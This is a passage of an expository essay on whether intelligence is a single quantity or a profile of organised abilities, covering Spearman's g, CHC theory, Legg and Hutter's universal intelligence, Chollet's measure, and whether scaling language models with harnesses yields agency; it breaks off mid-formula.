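# Is intelligence one quantity or many organised parts, and can scaling alone produce an active intelligence?

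## The two questions and the terms they need

Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what intelligence is. Large language models have added a further disagreement, about whether making such models bigger is enough to turn them into independent actors. A broken boiler illustrates both disagreements. A householder tells a chatbot that the radiators are cold and the pressure gauge reads close to zero. The language model behind the chatbot correctly replies that the system has probably lost water and that the householder should look for a leak and then refill it, but it does nothing more. A heating technician, in the same house on another errand, hears the pump straining without being told about it. She takes off the casing, measures the pressure to decide between two possible faults, orders a part and comes back another day to fit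 it. The next time she works on that make of boiler, she checks the same valve first.

The chatbot might well score higher than the technician on a written exam about heating. Whether that would make it more intelligent depends on what intelligence is. On the scalar view, one numerical scale can rank minds and machines by intelligence. Other people would list the exam mark, the manual skill and the practical judgement separately in an ability profile, which has one score for each ability and doesn't combine them into a single number. Still others think that scores describe the wrong thing, and that intelligence lies in an architecture, the arrangement of a system's parts and of the routes by which information passes between them. For example, a noise may stir the technician's memory, and the memory may change what she inspects.

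Whatever intelligence turns out to be, the technician did four things the chatbot did not. She chose her actions by their expected consequences, kept a goal from one day to another, sought information she lacked, and learned from the result. These are the four marks of an actively intelligent system. The second question is whether scaling alone would produce them. Scaling means increasing a model's size, training data and computation while keeping its basic design the same. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper revised in July 2026, Chai and Railton still call it an open question how far scale alone can yield reliable long-range planning and autonomous decisions.

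### Three claims that come apart

Arguments about AI tend to conflate three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false. The first is that a system's abilities are too uneven for a single number to describe. The second is that its mechanism consists of modules, parts that each do a specialised job and exchange limited information with the rest. The third is that the system has agency, meaning that it acts on its own initiative.

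Uneven scores can arise without separate modules. When one patient loses ability A after brain damage but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A, psychologists have conventionally concluded from this "double dissociation" that A and B run on separate machinery. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes an artificial neural network with one route and one mechanism that shows the same apparent pattern. The network's performance follows a bell curve, and some cases in the tails will look like a selective loss by chance. Modellers have reported conflicting results about how readily such networks produce the pattern, but one sound case is enough to show that a double dissociation doesn't prove separate machinery.

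A single statistical factor in test scores also does not imply a single mechanism. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in one factor, the g factor. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes a model in which van der Maas and colleagues applied equations from population biology to mental processes such as vocabulary, working memory and reasoning. Each process grows partly by itself and partly because the others have grown. A child's language and thinking, for example, improve each other. Many processes that help one another in this way can produce test scores that rise and fall together, without a general mechanism behind them.

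Agency is independent of both. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has about as lopsided an ability profile as possible. Chai and Railton note that people do not usually count it as an agent, because it takes no actions beyond prediction. A pocket calculator has separate circuits for the keys, the arithmetic and the display, but it does nothing until someone presses a key.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without a brain. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave it a two-armed bandit problem, which is like choosing between two slot machines whose pay-outs can be learned only by playing them. The mould compared the options and combined information from repeated samples. *Stepwise slime mould growth as a template for urban design* describes control that is spread over many rhythmically contracting units, each with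 a frequency that depends on its neighbours and on any food or light nearby. The mould is an agent only in a lenient sense of the word, but it does whatever choosing it does without specialised parts for choosing. Agency doesn't require an uneven profile either. One robot vacuum cleaner might beat another in every room and on every floor, and both would still act.

### From predicting text to taking actions

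The core of the chatbot is a generative model, a model of how data arise, which people can use to predict data or produce more. A language model is a generative model of text. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the example of a model that might learn that "A cat is" continues with "an animal" nine times in ten and with "cute" one time in ten.

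A language model acquires these probabilities in pretraining, its first training stage. A program runs through an enormous stock of existing text, compares the model's prediction at each point with what the text really contains, and adjusts the network to make the true continuation more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true continuation. If the text goes on with "an animal", the error is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1; if it goes on with "cute", the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Over a whole text the total is

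$$L = -\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$. Pretraining pushes this sum down. Nothing in the formula refers to an action or to what an action brought about. The text itself, of course, holds countless records of people acting, and much of the argument over scaling turns on what a network has to learn in order to predict them.

Reinforcement learning starts from a task instead. The system tries actions, and training adjusts it according to the reward they bring. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the usual procedure for language models in November 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*. The model receives a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps of thought or action, and submits a solution. A grader scores the solution, and that one score is the training signal for every step. In this basic form, the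 model learns nothing until it submits the solution. A value function, which is a running estimate of how well things are going, can let it learn earlier. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something has gone wrong before the game ends.

Even after both kinds of training, the model only turns text into more text. The rest of what an agent needs comes from the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. Macedo (2026) sets four conditions for a harness in *What makes a harness a harness*. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must offer tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself. It must manage what goes into the context, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into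 account at once. And it must include some check or limit that works even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

With such a harness, the boiler chatbot could read a pressure sensor every hour, look up a part number, order the part, and read the sensor again after the repair. Macedo points out that a system without the loop answers once and stops, as the householder's chatbot did. Both systems could use the same network.

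### Two readings of "scaling alone"

The claim that scaling alone produces active intelligence can mean two things. The strict reading allows only pretraining, with a larger network, more data and more computation. The broad reading keeps the same kind of network but adds reinforcement learning and a harness.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, holds a version of the broad view. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*, he restated a hypothesis he first wrote down in 2017, that clever methods matter little compared with a few ingredients. These are raw computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that developers can keep scaling, and technical conditions that keep training numerically stable. Pretraining supplies one such objective and reinforcement learning another, and Amodei reported that Anthropic sees the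 same scaling in both. Sutskever is less sure that the word "scaling" still fits. He told Patel that pretraining "was the thing to scale" and that it was one particular recipe. He said he "wouldn't even call it scaling" when discussing the later turn to reinforcement learning.

What counts as evidence depends on which reading is used. If an AI agent completes a long programming task unaided, its success supports at most the broad claim, because developers picked the training tasks, defined the rewards and wrote the loop. If a network with pretraining alone fails at the same task, that counts against the strict claim but not the broad one. The broad reading also has a weakness, because Amodei's list does not include a harness. If the agent's success turns out to depend heavily on the harness, scaling cannot fully explain it.

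Taken literally, the strict claim is false, because a network whose outputs are connected to nothing cannot act. The version worth testing is that pretraining already produces the ability to weigh consequences, plan and seek information, and a harness only lets the system use that ability to act. Some researchers reject both versions and propose a different design. One proposal is a purpose-built world model, an internal model that predicts how the world changes, including in response to the system's own actions. Another is active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to keep an agent's observations close to what its model predicts and the agent prefers.

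### How much agency requires

Some philosophers would not accept that a system with the four marks is an agent. On the standard conception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, to act is to act intentionally, and the standard theory adds that the agent's mental states and events cause the action. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) applies this to machines, arguing that AI systems are not known to have beliefs and desires of the traditional kind, which suggests that they lack the basic characteristics of genuine agency. That inference is weak, because not knowing whether AI systems have such states is little evidence that they lack them. The standard conception also faces a more general problem, since, according to the same encyclopedia entry, beings that are incapable of intentional action seem to show genuine agency too.

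At the permissive end, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) counts a language model as a full planning agent if it sits inside a larger program that lets it observe, reflect and plan. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that formal accounts of agency use goal-directed and adaptive behaviour as criteria. It also cautions that a system that learned from rewards may not have adopted the reward as its own goal, which bears on the second mark.

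There is also a dispute about whether agency has a threshold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think it does. On their account, an agent's actions and goals depend on its history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and its actions change all three. An agent also develops goals that nobody gave it. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned from its companions to crack food open with a stone may start cracking everything else it finds. By this standard, they judged that the language models of their time were not yet agents. They made a partial exception for a 2023 experiment in which language models controlled the inhabitants of a small simulated town. These inhabitants planned from their own remembered experiences and could pass for genuine agents inside that closed world.

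Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They score systems on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. This gives each system a profile rather than a place in a single ranking, so the dispute over whether intelligence is one quantity or many parts also applies to agency. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, scores low but still counts as an agent to some degree. The four marks are closer to this approach. They come in degrees, assume nothing about consciousness, and can be tested separately. They include keeping a goal but not forming new ones, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require.

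### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) names the two ends of a spectrum of views about intelligence. Realists hold that one universal computational process constitutes intelligence wherever it occurs, that science can discover it, and that systems can meaningfully be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists hold that there are many such processes, each intelligible only in its own setting, and that no common standard exists for comparing them. For example, a desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, but in a forest full of obstacles this method would fail and landmarks would work better. Pluralists conclude that there is no best navigator, while realists reply that both methods are approximate solutions to one abstract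 problem, planning a path under uncertainty.

Realists and pluralists also disagree about scaling curves, which show models improving smoothly as they grow. Realists see improvement across many fields at once as a sign of convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists think it shows that developers have become good at optimising for tests of their own making. Oldenburg and colleagues illustrate this with Bubeck and colleagues, who in 2023 called OpenAI's GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, and with Melanie Mitchell, who in 2021 borrowed a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon. Mitchell was writing about systems that preceded GPT-4, so the two views are less directly opposed than they appear. Still, more scaling data would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the tests measure.

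Few researchers hold either extreme view. Someone may believe in one universal process but still test each ability separately because they lack a good universal measure. The labels also fit the scalar view and its rivals only roughly. A researcher can find a single ranking useful without believing in a universal algorithm, and one who compares people with machines ability by ability accepts more comparison than a thorough pluralist would.

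The labels also don't determine an answer about scaling. Oldenburg and colleagues list confidence in scaling laws among the signs of realism, but one of their main examples of a realist theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward across environments, and its definition doesn't involve pretraining. A pluralist could expect larger models to plan, keep goals and learn from their mistakes, but deny that this would make them more intelligent than an octopus.

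## The case for intelligence as one quantity

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman examined how schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English and mathematics correlated with each other and with the children's ability to tell two musical pitches apart. All the correlations were positive, meaning that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others and to have a better ear for pitch. Some of the correlations could easily have been negative, since an hour spent on Latin is an hour not spent on algebra. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across many other kinds of mental test, and the case for treating human intelligence as one quantity rests mainly on it.

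### Spearman's general factor

Spearman explained the pattern by supposing that one general factor, g, contributes to every test, and that each test also draws on something of its own:

$$x_i = \lambda_i\, g + e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a person's score on test $i$, and $g$ is that person's level on the general factor. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the test depends on $g$. The remainder $e_i$ covers everything specific to the test, such as a special talent, practice or luck on the day. Scores and $g$ are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The model assumes that the remainders are unrelated to $g$ and to one another.

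If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings on g. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a number-series test 0.7 and a test of mentally rotating shapes 0.6. Vocabulary and number series should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and rotation at 0.48, and number series and rotation at 0.42. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in people's scores that g explains. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average.

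The other half leaves a lot of room for individual strengths and weaknesses, so the model doesn't imply that clever people are good at everything. A person whose g is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.6 standard deviations above average on the rotation test, but the remainder on that test has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the remainders follow a bell curve, more than one in five such people will score below average at rotating shapes.

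With three tests the model can hardly fail, because some set of loadings fits almost any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to prove the model wrong. Suppose a digit-recall test has a loading of 0.5, so that it correlates at 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with number series and 0.30 with rotation. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the model requires the product of the two pairs' correlations to be the same each time. Here the products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168.

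Real collections of tests usually fail this strict requirement. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more closely with each other than g alone would predict. Psychologists who accept g have therefore generally added narrower factors for groups of similar tests. The weaker claim that g is the largest single source of the differences that tests share still holds. In broad collections of tests, g typically accounts for about 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

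The scores also predict more than performance on other tests. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern one, had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and its results predicted how well children did at school. Legg and Hutter, AI researchers looking for a definition of intelligence that would fit machines, reviewed this literature in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They reported wide agreement that standard intelligence tests measure approximately the same thing, that a person's results stay stable over time, and that the results predict academic performance in particular. Some of the tests that depend most on g, such as Raven's progressive matrices, contain only patterns of shapes, so g can't be just a large vocabulary.

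None of this shows what g is. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists treat it as a unified mental capacity, while pluralists treat it as a useful statistical construct that may not correspond to anything in nature. Van der Maas and colleagues used a model to show that mental processes that help one another grow could produce the same correlations. Factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work, explains differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to exactly the same degree would contribute nothing to g, however much everyone relied on it.

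### A definition for any agent

An IQ score compares a person with other people. In the original version, a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120, while modern tests place each person on a bell curve centred on 100. Legg and Hutter thought this comparison unsuitable for machines, because some machines could perform many orders of magnitude better than others and the distribution of their performance would keep changing as technology advanced. They also pointed out that a program, unlike a person, might get a respectable IQ score by combining special routines for number series, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be next to useless at anything else.

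They therefore collected definitions of intelligence from experts and distilled them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it, which they call universal intelligence, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The agent, $\pi$, is formally a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment, $\mu$, is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A maze is an environment in this sense, and so is a chess opponent. Rewards stand in for goals, much as a trainer uses treats to set a goal for a dog that can't understand instructions. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment from start to finish, and it never exceeds 1. $E$ is the set of all environments that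 keep to this limit and whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. $\sum$ means adding up the agent's results over all these environments, and the total, $\Upsilon$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. Each environment has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each additional bit halves the weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is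 in faces the same kind of choice, and the weights favour agents that expect simple patterns.

The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and is useless in almost all others. A basic learning program scores higher if it records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. A program that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate the benefit of looking ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each time and climbing earns nothing, so an agent that considers only the next reward will hardly ever climb. It therefore rarely gets the reward for sliding down, which is sixteen times what a rest would have earned at that point.

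AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing agents in a large random sample of environments. They admitted they didn't know how well a person would do, since much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

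This score depends on most of the abilities that distinguish an actively intelligent system. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in, so it has to act to find out, learn from the result and plan for later rewards. A system that only predicts a sequence it can't influence has a much narrower task. But the score doesn't depend on how the agent works inside. A huge table of precomputed answers would get the same score as an algorithm that took the same actions, and Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. One could therefore agree with their measure and still think that only a system made of many specialised parts could score well on it. The measure also leaves out efficiency, whereas François Chollet's rival definition is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

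### Who chooses the weights?

Pluralists object to the formula even before the weights are applied. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that adding up results from different environments assumes they are comparable. Before weighting, a reward of 0.9 for getting through a maze counts the same as a reward of 0.9 for winning at cards.

Someone who accepts the comparison still has to choose a reference machine, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a weight of 1/2 and a card game with a weight of 1/4. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.2 at cards, while agent B scores 0.4 in the maze and 0.9 at cards.

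| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 1/2, cards 1/4 | 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 | 0.20 + 0.225 = 0.425 |
| Maze 1/4, cards 1/2 | 0.225 + 0.10 = 0.325 | 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55 |

With the first set of weights A is more intelligent, and with the second set B is. The agents are the same in both cases, but the maze now takes a two-bit program to describe instead of a one-bit program, and the card game takes one bit instead of two. Using a different reference machine can change the program lengths in this way, just as some things take fewer words to say in French than in English.

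A theorem limits the effect of changing the reference machine, but not enough to keep rankings stable. Any reference machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing machines can lengthen an environment's description by at most the length of that program. This fixed addition hardly matters when measuring the complexity of long descriptions, but it matters here because each bit of difference doubles or halves an environment's weight. In the example, a one-bit difference in each description was enough to reverse the ranking.

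In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) criticised a measure that Hutter had helped to invent, showing how heavily its scores can depend on the weights given to environments. In one proof, they construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. If this environment receives 99.9 per cent of the total weight and all other environments share the rest, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. These weights meet the formal requirements because every computable environment still has some weight.

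Conversely, a second result shows that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, some choice of weights brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. Even an agent that does nothing can count as almost maximally intelligent. This happens when a large weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but withholds all reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

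Defenders can answer that nobody would use such weights. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as both reference machines were simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the reference machines in their own proofs are unnatural.

No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One could require that each candidate and a standard machine be able to imitate each other with only a short translation program, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Requiring a short translation in only one direction also excludes very little. For example, a machine that makes an agent follow an arbitrary rule whenever the agent expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so needs at most ten extra bits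 to imitate an ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by comparing them with one another. He weighted each machine by how easily others could imitate it and looked for a set of weights that stayed stable under this procedure, but no such set exists.

Another way to avoid depending on weights is to rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent ranks above another in this sense. For any agent, some environment rewards what it does and punishes the alternative.

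The practical reply, to prefer natural reference machines, is still a good one. If several simple machines ranked real agents in roughly the same order, the existence of perverse ones wouldn't matter much, just as the possibility of an unfair exam doesn't make school exams useless. But Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of human opinions about which tasks count, and a preference for natural machines brings human judgement back in. The case for one scale then depends on how abilities correlate in the environments people care about.

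### Intelligence as a useful generalisation

Scott Alexander defends the view that intelligence is one quantity on this ground, without a formula, in the Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He was answering the charge that people who speak of AI becoming more intelligent are Platonists, who believe in a pure essence of intelligence that exists apart from particular skills. Alexander thinks intelligence exists only in the fuzzy way that other concepts do, as a bundle of useful correlations.

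Alexander compares intelligence to strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and a test of grip. One word can cover all of this because the results nearly always go together. The question of whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger at lifting. If arm strength, grip strength and winning fights turned out to be unrelated, people would be right to drop the word "strength".

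According to Alexander, intelligence passes the same test. He reports that verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strengths of a person's two hands, which correlate at 0.76. He also mentions that the chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander thinks it is right to be surprised both that the best chess player in the world didn't score much higher and that a man who stood out for chess alone still scored in the top few per cent.

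He attributes the correlations to ordinary causes. Good schooling and good health help with many tasks, and exposure to lead harms many abilities. Brain size and the insulation of nerve fibres probably play some part too. To explain differences between species, he stresses the number of neurons and the time an animal has to learn, while allowing for specialised instincts such as a bird's sense of direction. His account is compatible with much of the pluralist view, because he ranks Einstein above a toddler but doesn't try to rank him against Beethoven.

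The lesson from experience in Alexander's title is about AI. In the 2000s and 2010s, he writes, many researchers thought general intelligence was an illusion and expected progress to come from expert knowledge of language or vision. OpenAI instead trained large general networks on more data with more computation, and it worked. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is the claim that such methods outperform hand-built expertise. This success supports a general way of building systems, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence is one quantity, because one training method could produce many separate skills, some strong and some weak.

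Alexander argues that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough to improve themselves further, is at least a coherent idea. He imagines a box of steroids with a lid that only a strong person can open. Anyone who opens it can become stronger, and this doesn't depend on strength having an essence. In the same way, a system that designs better computer chips than people do could help to build its own successor. The argument requires only that the abilities involved in building AI improve together, even if other abilities don't, so it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single scale.

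### Do people share a g factor because they share a design?

The evidence from people may not carry over to machines. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to Alexander's post, argues that people show a g factor largely because they share an architecture. Nearly everyone can see, remember, use language, control their body and pursue simple goals, whereas AI systems can lack any of these abilities entirely. The two halves of the SAT are also rather similar, since both are written exams. The reply suggests a "football quotient" that combines a written exam with playing on the pitch. GPT-4 would probably do very well on the exam but couldn't play, while a trained monkey might manage some football but would fail the exam. The reply therefore considers whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car to be a bad question.

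This is a serious objection to using human test results as evidence about machines in general. Spearman's method can detect only what varies among the people tested, and almost all of them have a memory and a visual system. But the objection does not apply to Alexander's comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4, since both are language models of broadly similar design. According to the reply itself, the concept of intelligence is useful for such comparisons.

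Differences in nerve cells, rather than a shared arrangement of parts, might also explain g. Any one brain uses much the same kinds of nerve cell throughout, and the properties of those cells vary from person to person. Cells that work slightly better would improve vocabulary, mental rotation and reaction time together. Among AI systems, the amount of computation and the quality of the underlying software could similarly affect many abilities at once, even in systems that are otherwise quite different. More computation, for example, could improve both a language model and a self-driving car.

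Even so, it wouldn't enable the car to take the SAT, and a common cause of improvement puts systems on a common scale only if they can take the same tests. Developers have moved some way towards this by training single models on text, images and sound together, so the gap between unlike systems results partly from how people choose to build them.

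## The case for intelligence as a profile of separate abilities

In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone studied the same kind of test scores as Spearman and concluded that they reflected seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, skill with numbers and spatial visualisation. At first he rejected g altogether.

Test scores could support both separate abilities and a general factor. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6 with each other, two spatial tests also correlate at 0.6, and every verbal test correlates at 0.3 with every spatial one. A single factor can't produce this pattern, because 0.6 × 0.6 would have to equal 0.3 × 0.3. A verbal factor and a spatial factor can produce it if each test has a loading of about 0.77 on its own factor, but only if the two factors correlate at 0.5. People who are good with words then tend to be good with shapes too, and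 a general factor could explain why.

Thurstone eventually accepted a general factor, g, above his seven separate factors. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* calls this arrangement an illusory compromise, because psychologists settle on the separate factors first and add g afterwards. It favours a model in which every test depends directly on both g and a narrower factor. This model, like Thurstone's, keeps g and the separate abilities.

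### Which human abilities hold up

In 1993 another American psychologist, John Carroll, published a hierarchy of mental abilities based on extensive factor analysis. The review *Giftedness* describes it as having g at the top, eight broad abilities such as visual perception and processing speed in the middle, and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had a similar list of broad abilities but no g above it. Psychologists now usually combine the two theories as Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has grown to include 16 broad abilities.

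Horn and Carroll disagreed about g, despite the joint name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that Richard Woodcock, a developer of intelligence tests, negotiated the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and that it came to annoy both men. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural.

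The broad abilities have good support. McGrew cites an analysis of six test batteries, with data from more than 3,900 people, that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests. Critics have called some of the earlier evidence circular, because test authors designed their tests around the theory and then used the results to confirm it. McGrew, who worked on those tests, grants that this criticism was fair at first but thinks later research has made it moot. The criticism still has some force, since by his own account CHC became the basis for most of the major tests that psychologists give to individuals. The abilities also correlate with one another, so they are separate only in the sense that psychologists can tell them apart.

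Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, first published in 1983, now lists eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, visual-spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, musical, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic. Gardner holds that each works relatively independently of the others and has its own neural networks. He and a colleague acknowledged that substantial correlations between the eight would undermine the claim of independence.

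*Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (Waterhouse, 2023) describes a study in which Visser and colleagues tested 200 people on all of Gardner's eight intelligences and found that scores on most correlated. Gardner objected that the tests relied on language and logic. That is a reasonable worry, since a poor reader may do badly on any written test, but Gardner chose not to develop standard tests that would avoid the problem. In another study, 294 children completed an ordinary aptitude battery and tasks based on his theory, including musical and physical ones. The scores formed two factors, one for each set of tasks. Ordinary tests may therefore miss something that Gardner's tasks measure, but the result gives no sign of several independent intelligences.

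*Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* defends Gardner's theory by matching more than 500 studies of brain function to his eight intelligences. But people who are good at music may still tend to be good at arithmetic, even if the two activate different parts of the brain. There is thus little support for Gardner's eight independent intelligences, but a lot for the correlated abilities of the CHC hierarchy.

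### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Cattell distinguished crystallised ability, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from fluid ability, which is the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that tests of machines have concentrated on crystallised ability when they should measure fluid ability. When a person plays chess well, we can infer some general ability, because the person had to learn the game. The same inference fails for machines because, as Chollet points out, developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying huge amounts of practice.

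Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most like the present one and repeats the action recorded there. With unlimited data it could master any video game, although it hardly generalises at all. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players at a version of the video game Dota 2 restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters. Within days of its opening to the public, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

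Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. His measure takes account of the knowledge the system started with (its priors), the experience it needed, and the generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the task demands more than repeating what worked before. In simplified form, when a system reaches a given level of skill at a task, the credit it earns is proportional to

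$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose two systems start with one unit of prior knowledge and reach the same level at the same task, one after 3 units of experience and the other after 15. Dividing by prior knowledge plus experience means dividing by 4 for the first system and 16 for the second, so the first scores four times as high, even though both would get the same mark on an exam at the end.

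This measure also produces a number, but only for a chosen range of tasks, and Chollet considers the relative value of different ranges entirely subjective. He rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of one absolute scale for all minds. To explain how g can exist without being universal, he compares it to physical fitness, much as Alexander compared intelligence to strength. People's results in different sports would correlate too, but the fittest person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

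### Too many goals to weight

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel have developed such doubts into an argument against any single ranking of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. A system may be good at achieving one kind of goal in one kind of environment and bad at another. Because there are a great many kinds of goals and environments, intelligence varies along many dimensions.

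To turn all this into one score, someone has to divide goals and environments into types, weight the types, measure performance on each and choose a rule for combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these choices are arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different figure, and nothing makes either one correct. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem in mathematical form, because its scores depend on the choice of weights.

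Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to two possible solutions. They say that counting only the tasks people care about favours whatever one species happens to be good at. People learn to speak easily, but they can't sense electric fields in water and they reason poorly about abstract propositions. The other solution is to find a real general ability that underlies performance everywhere. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object, much as the reply to Alexander did, that correlations found in people may not carry over to machines.

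Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Gardner for the claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. This part of their case is weak, because test batteries consistently show positive correlations. Their argument about machines doesn't depend on this claim, but like the case for a single scale, it does depend on how closely abilities correlate. If a machine's abilities rose and fell together, most reasonable weights would produce much the same ranking. They partly allow for this when they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. Factor analyses of AI scores can test how weak those correlations are.

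Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", meaning that AI's strengths and failures don't follow the human pattern. Their main example is image classifiers. An engineer can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a normally accurate classifier will mislabel it. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people can't see, which challenges critics' conclusion that these programs never learned the concept. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore warn against judging a system's overall ability from one absurd mistake or one excellent IQ score.

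Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They define it as expected performance over a distribution of tasks,

$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)],$$

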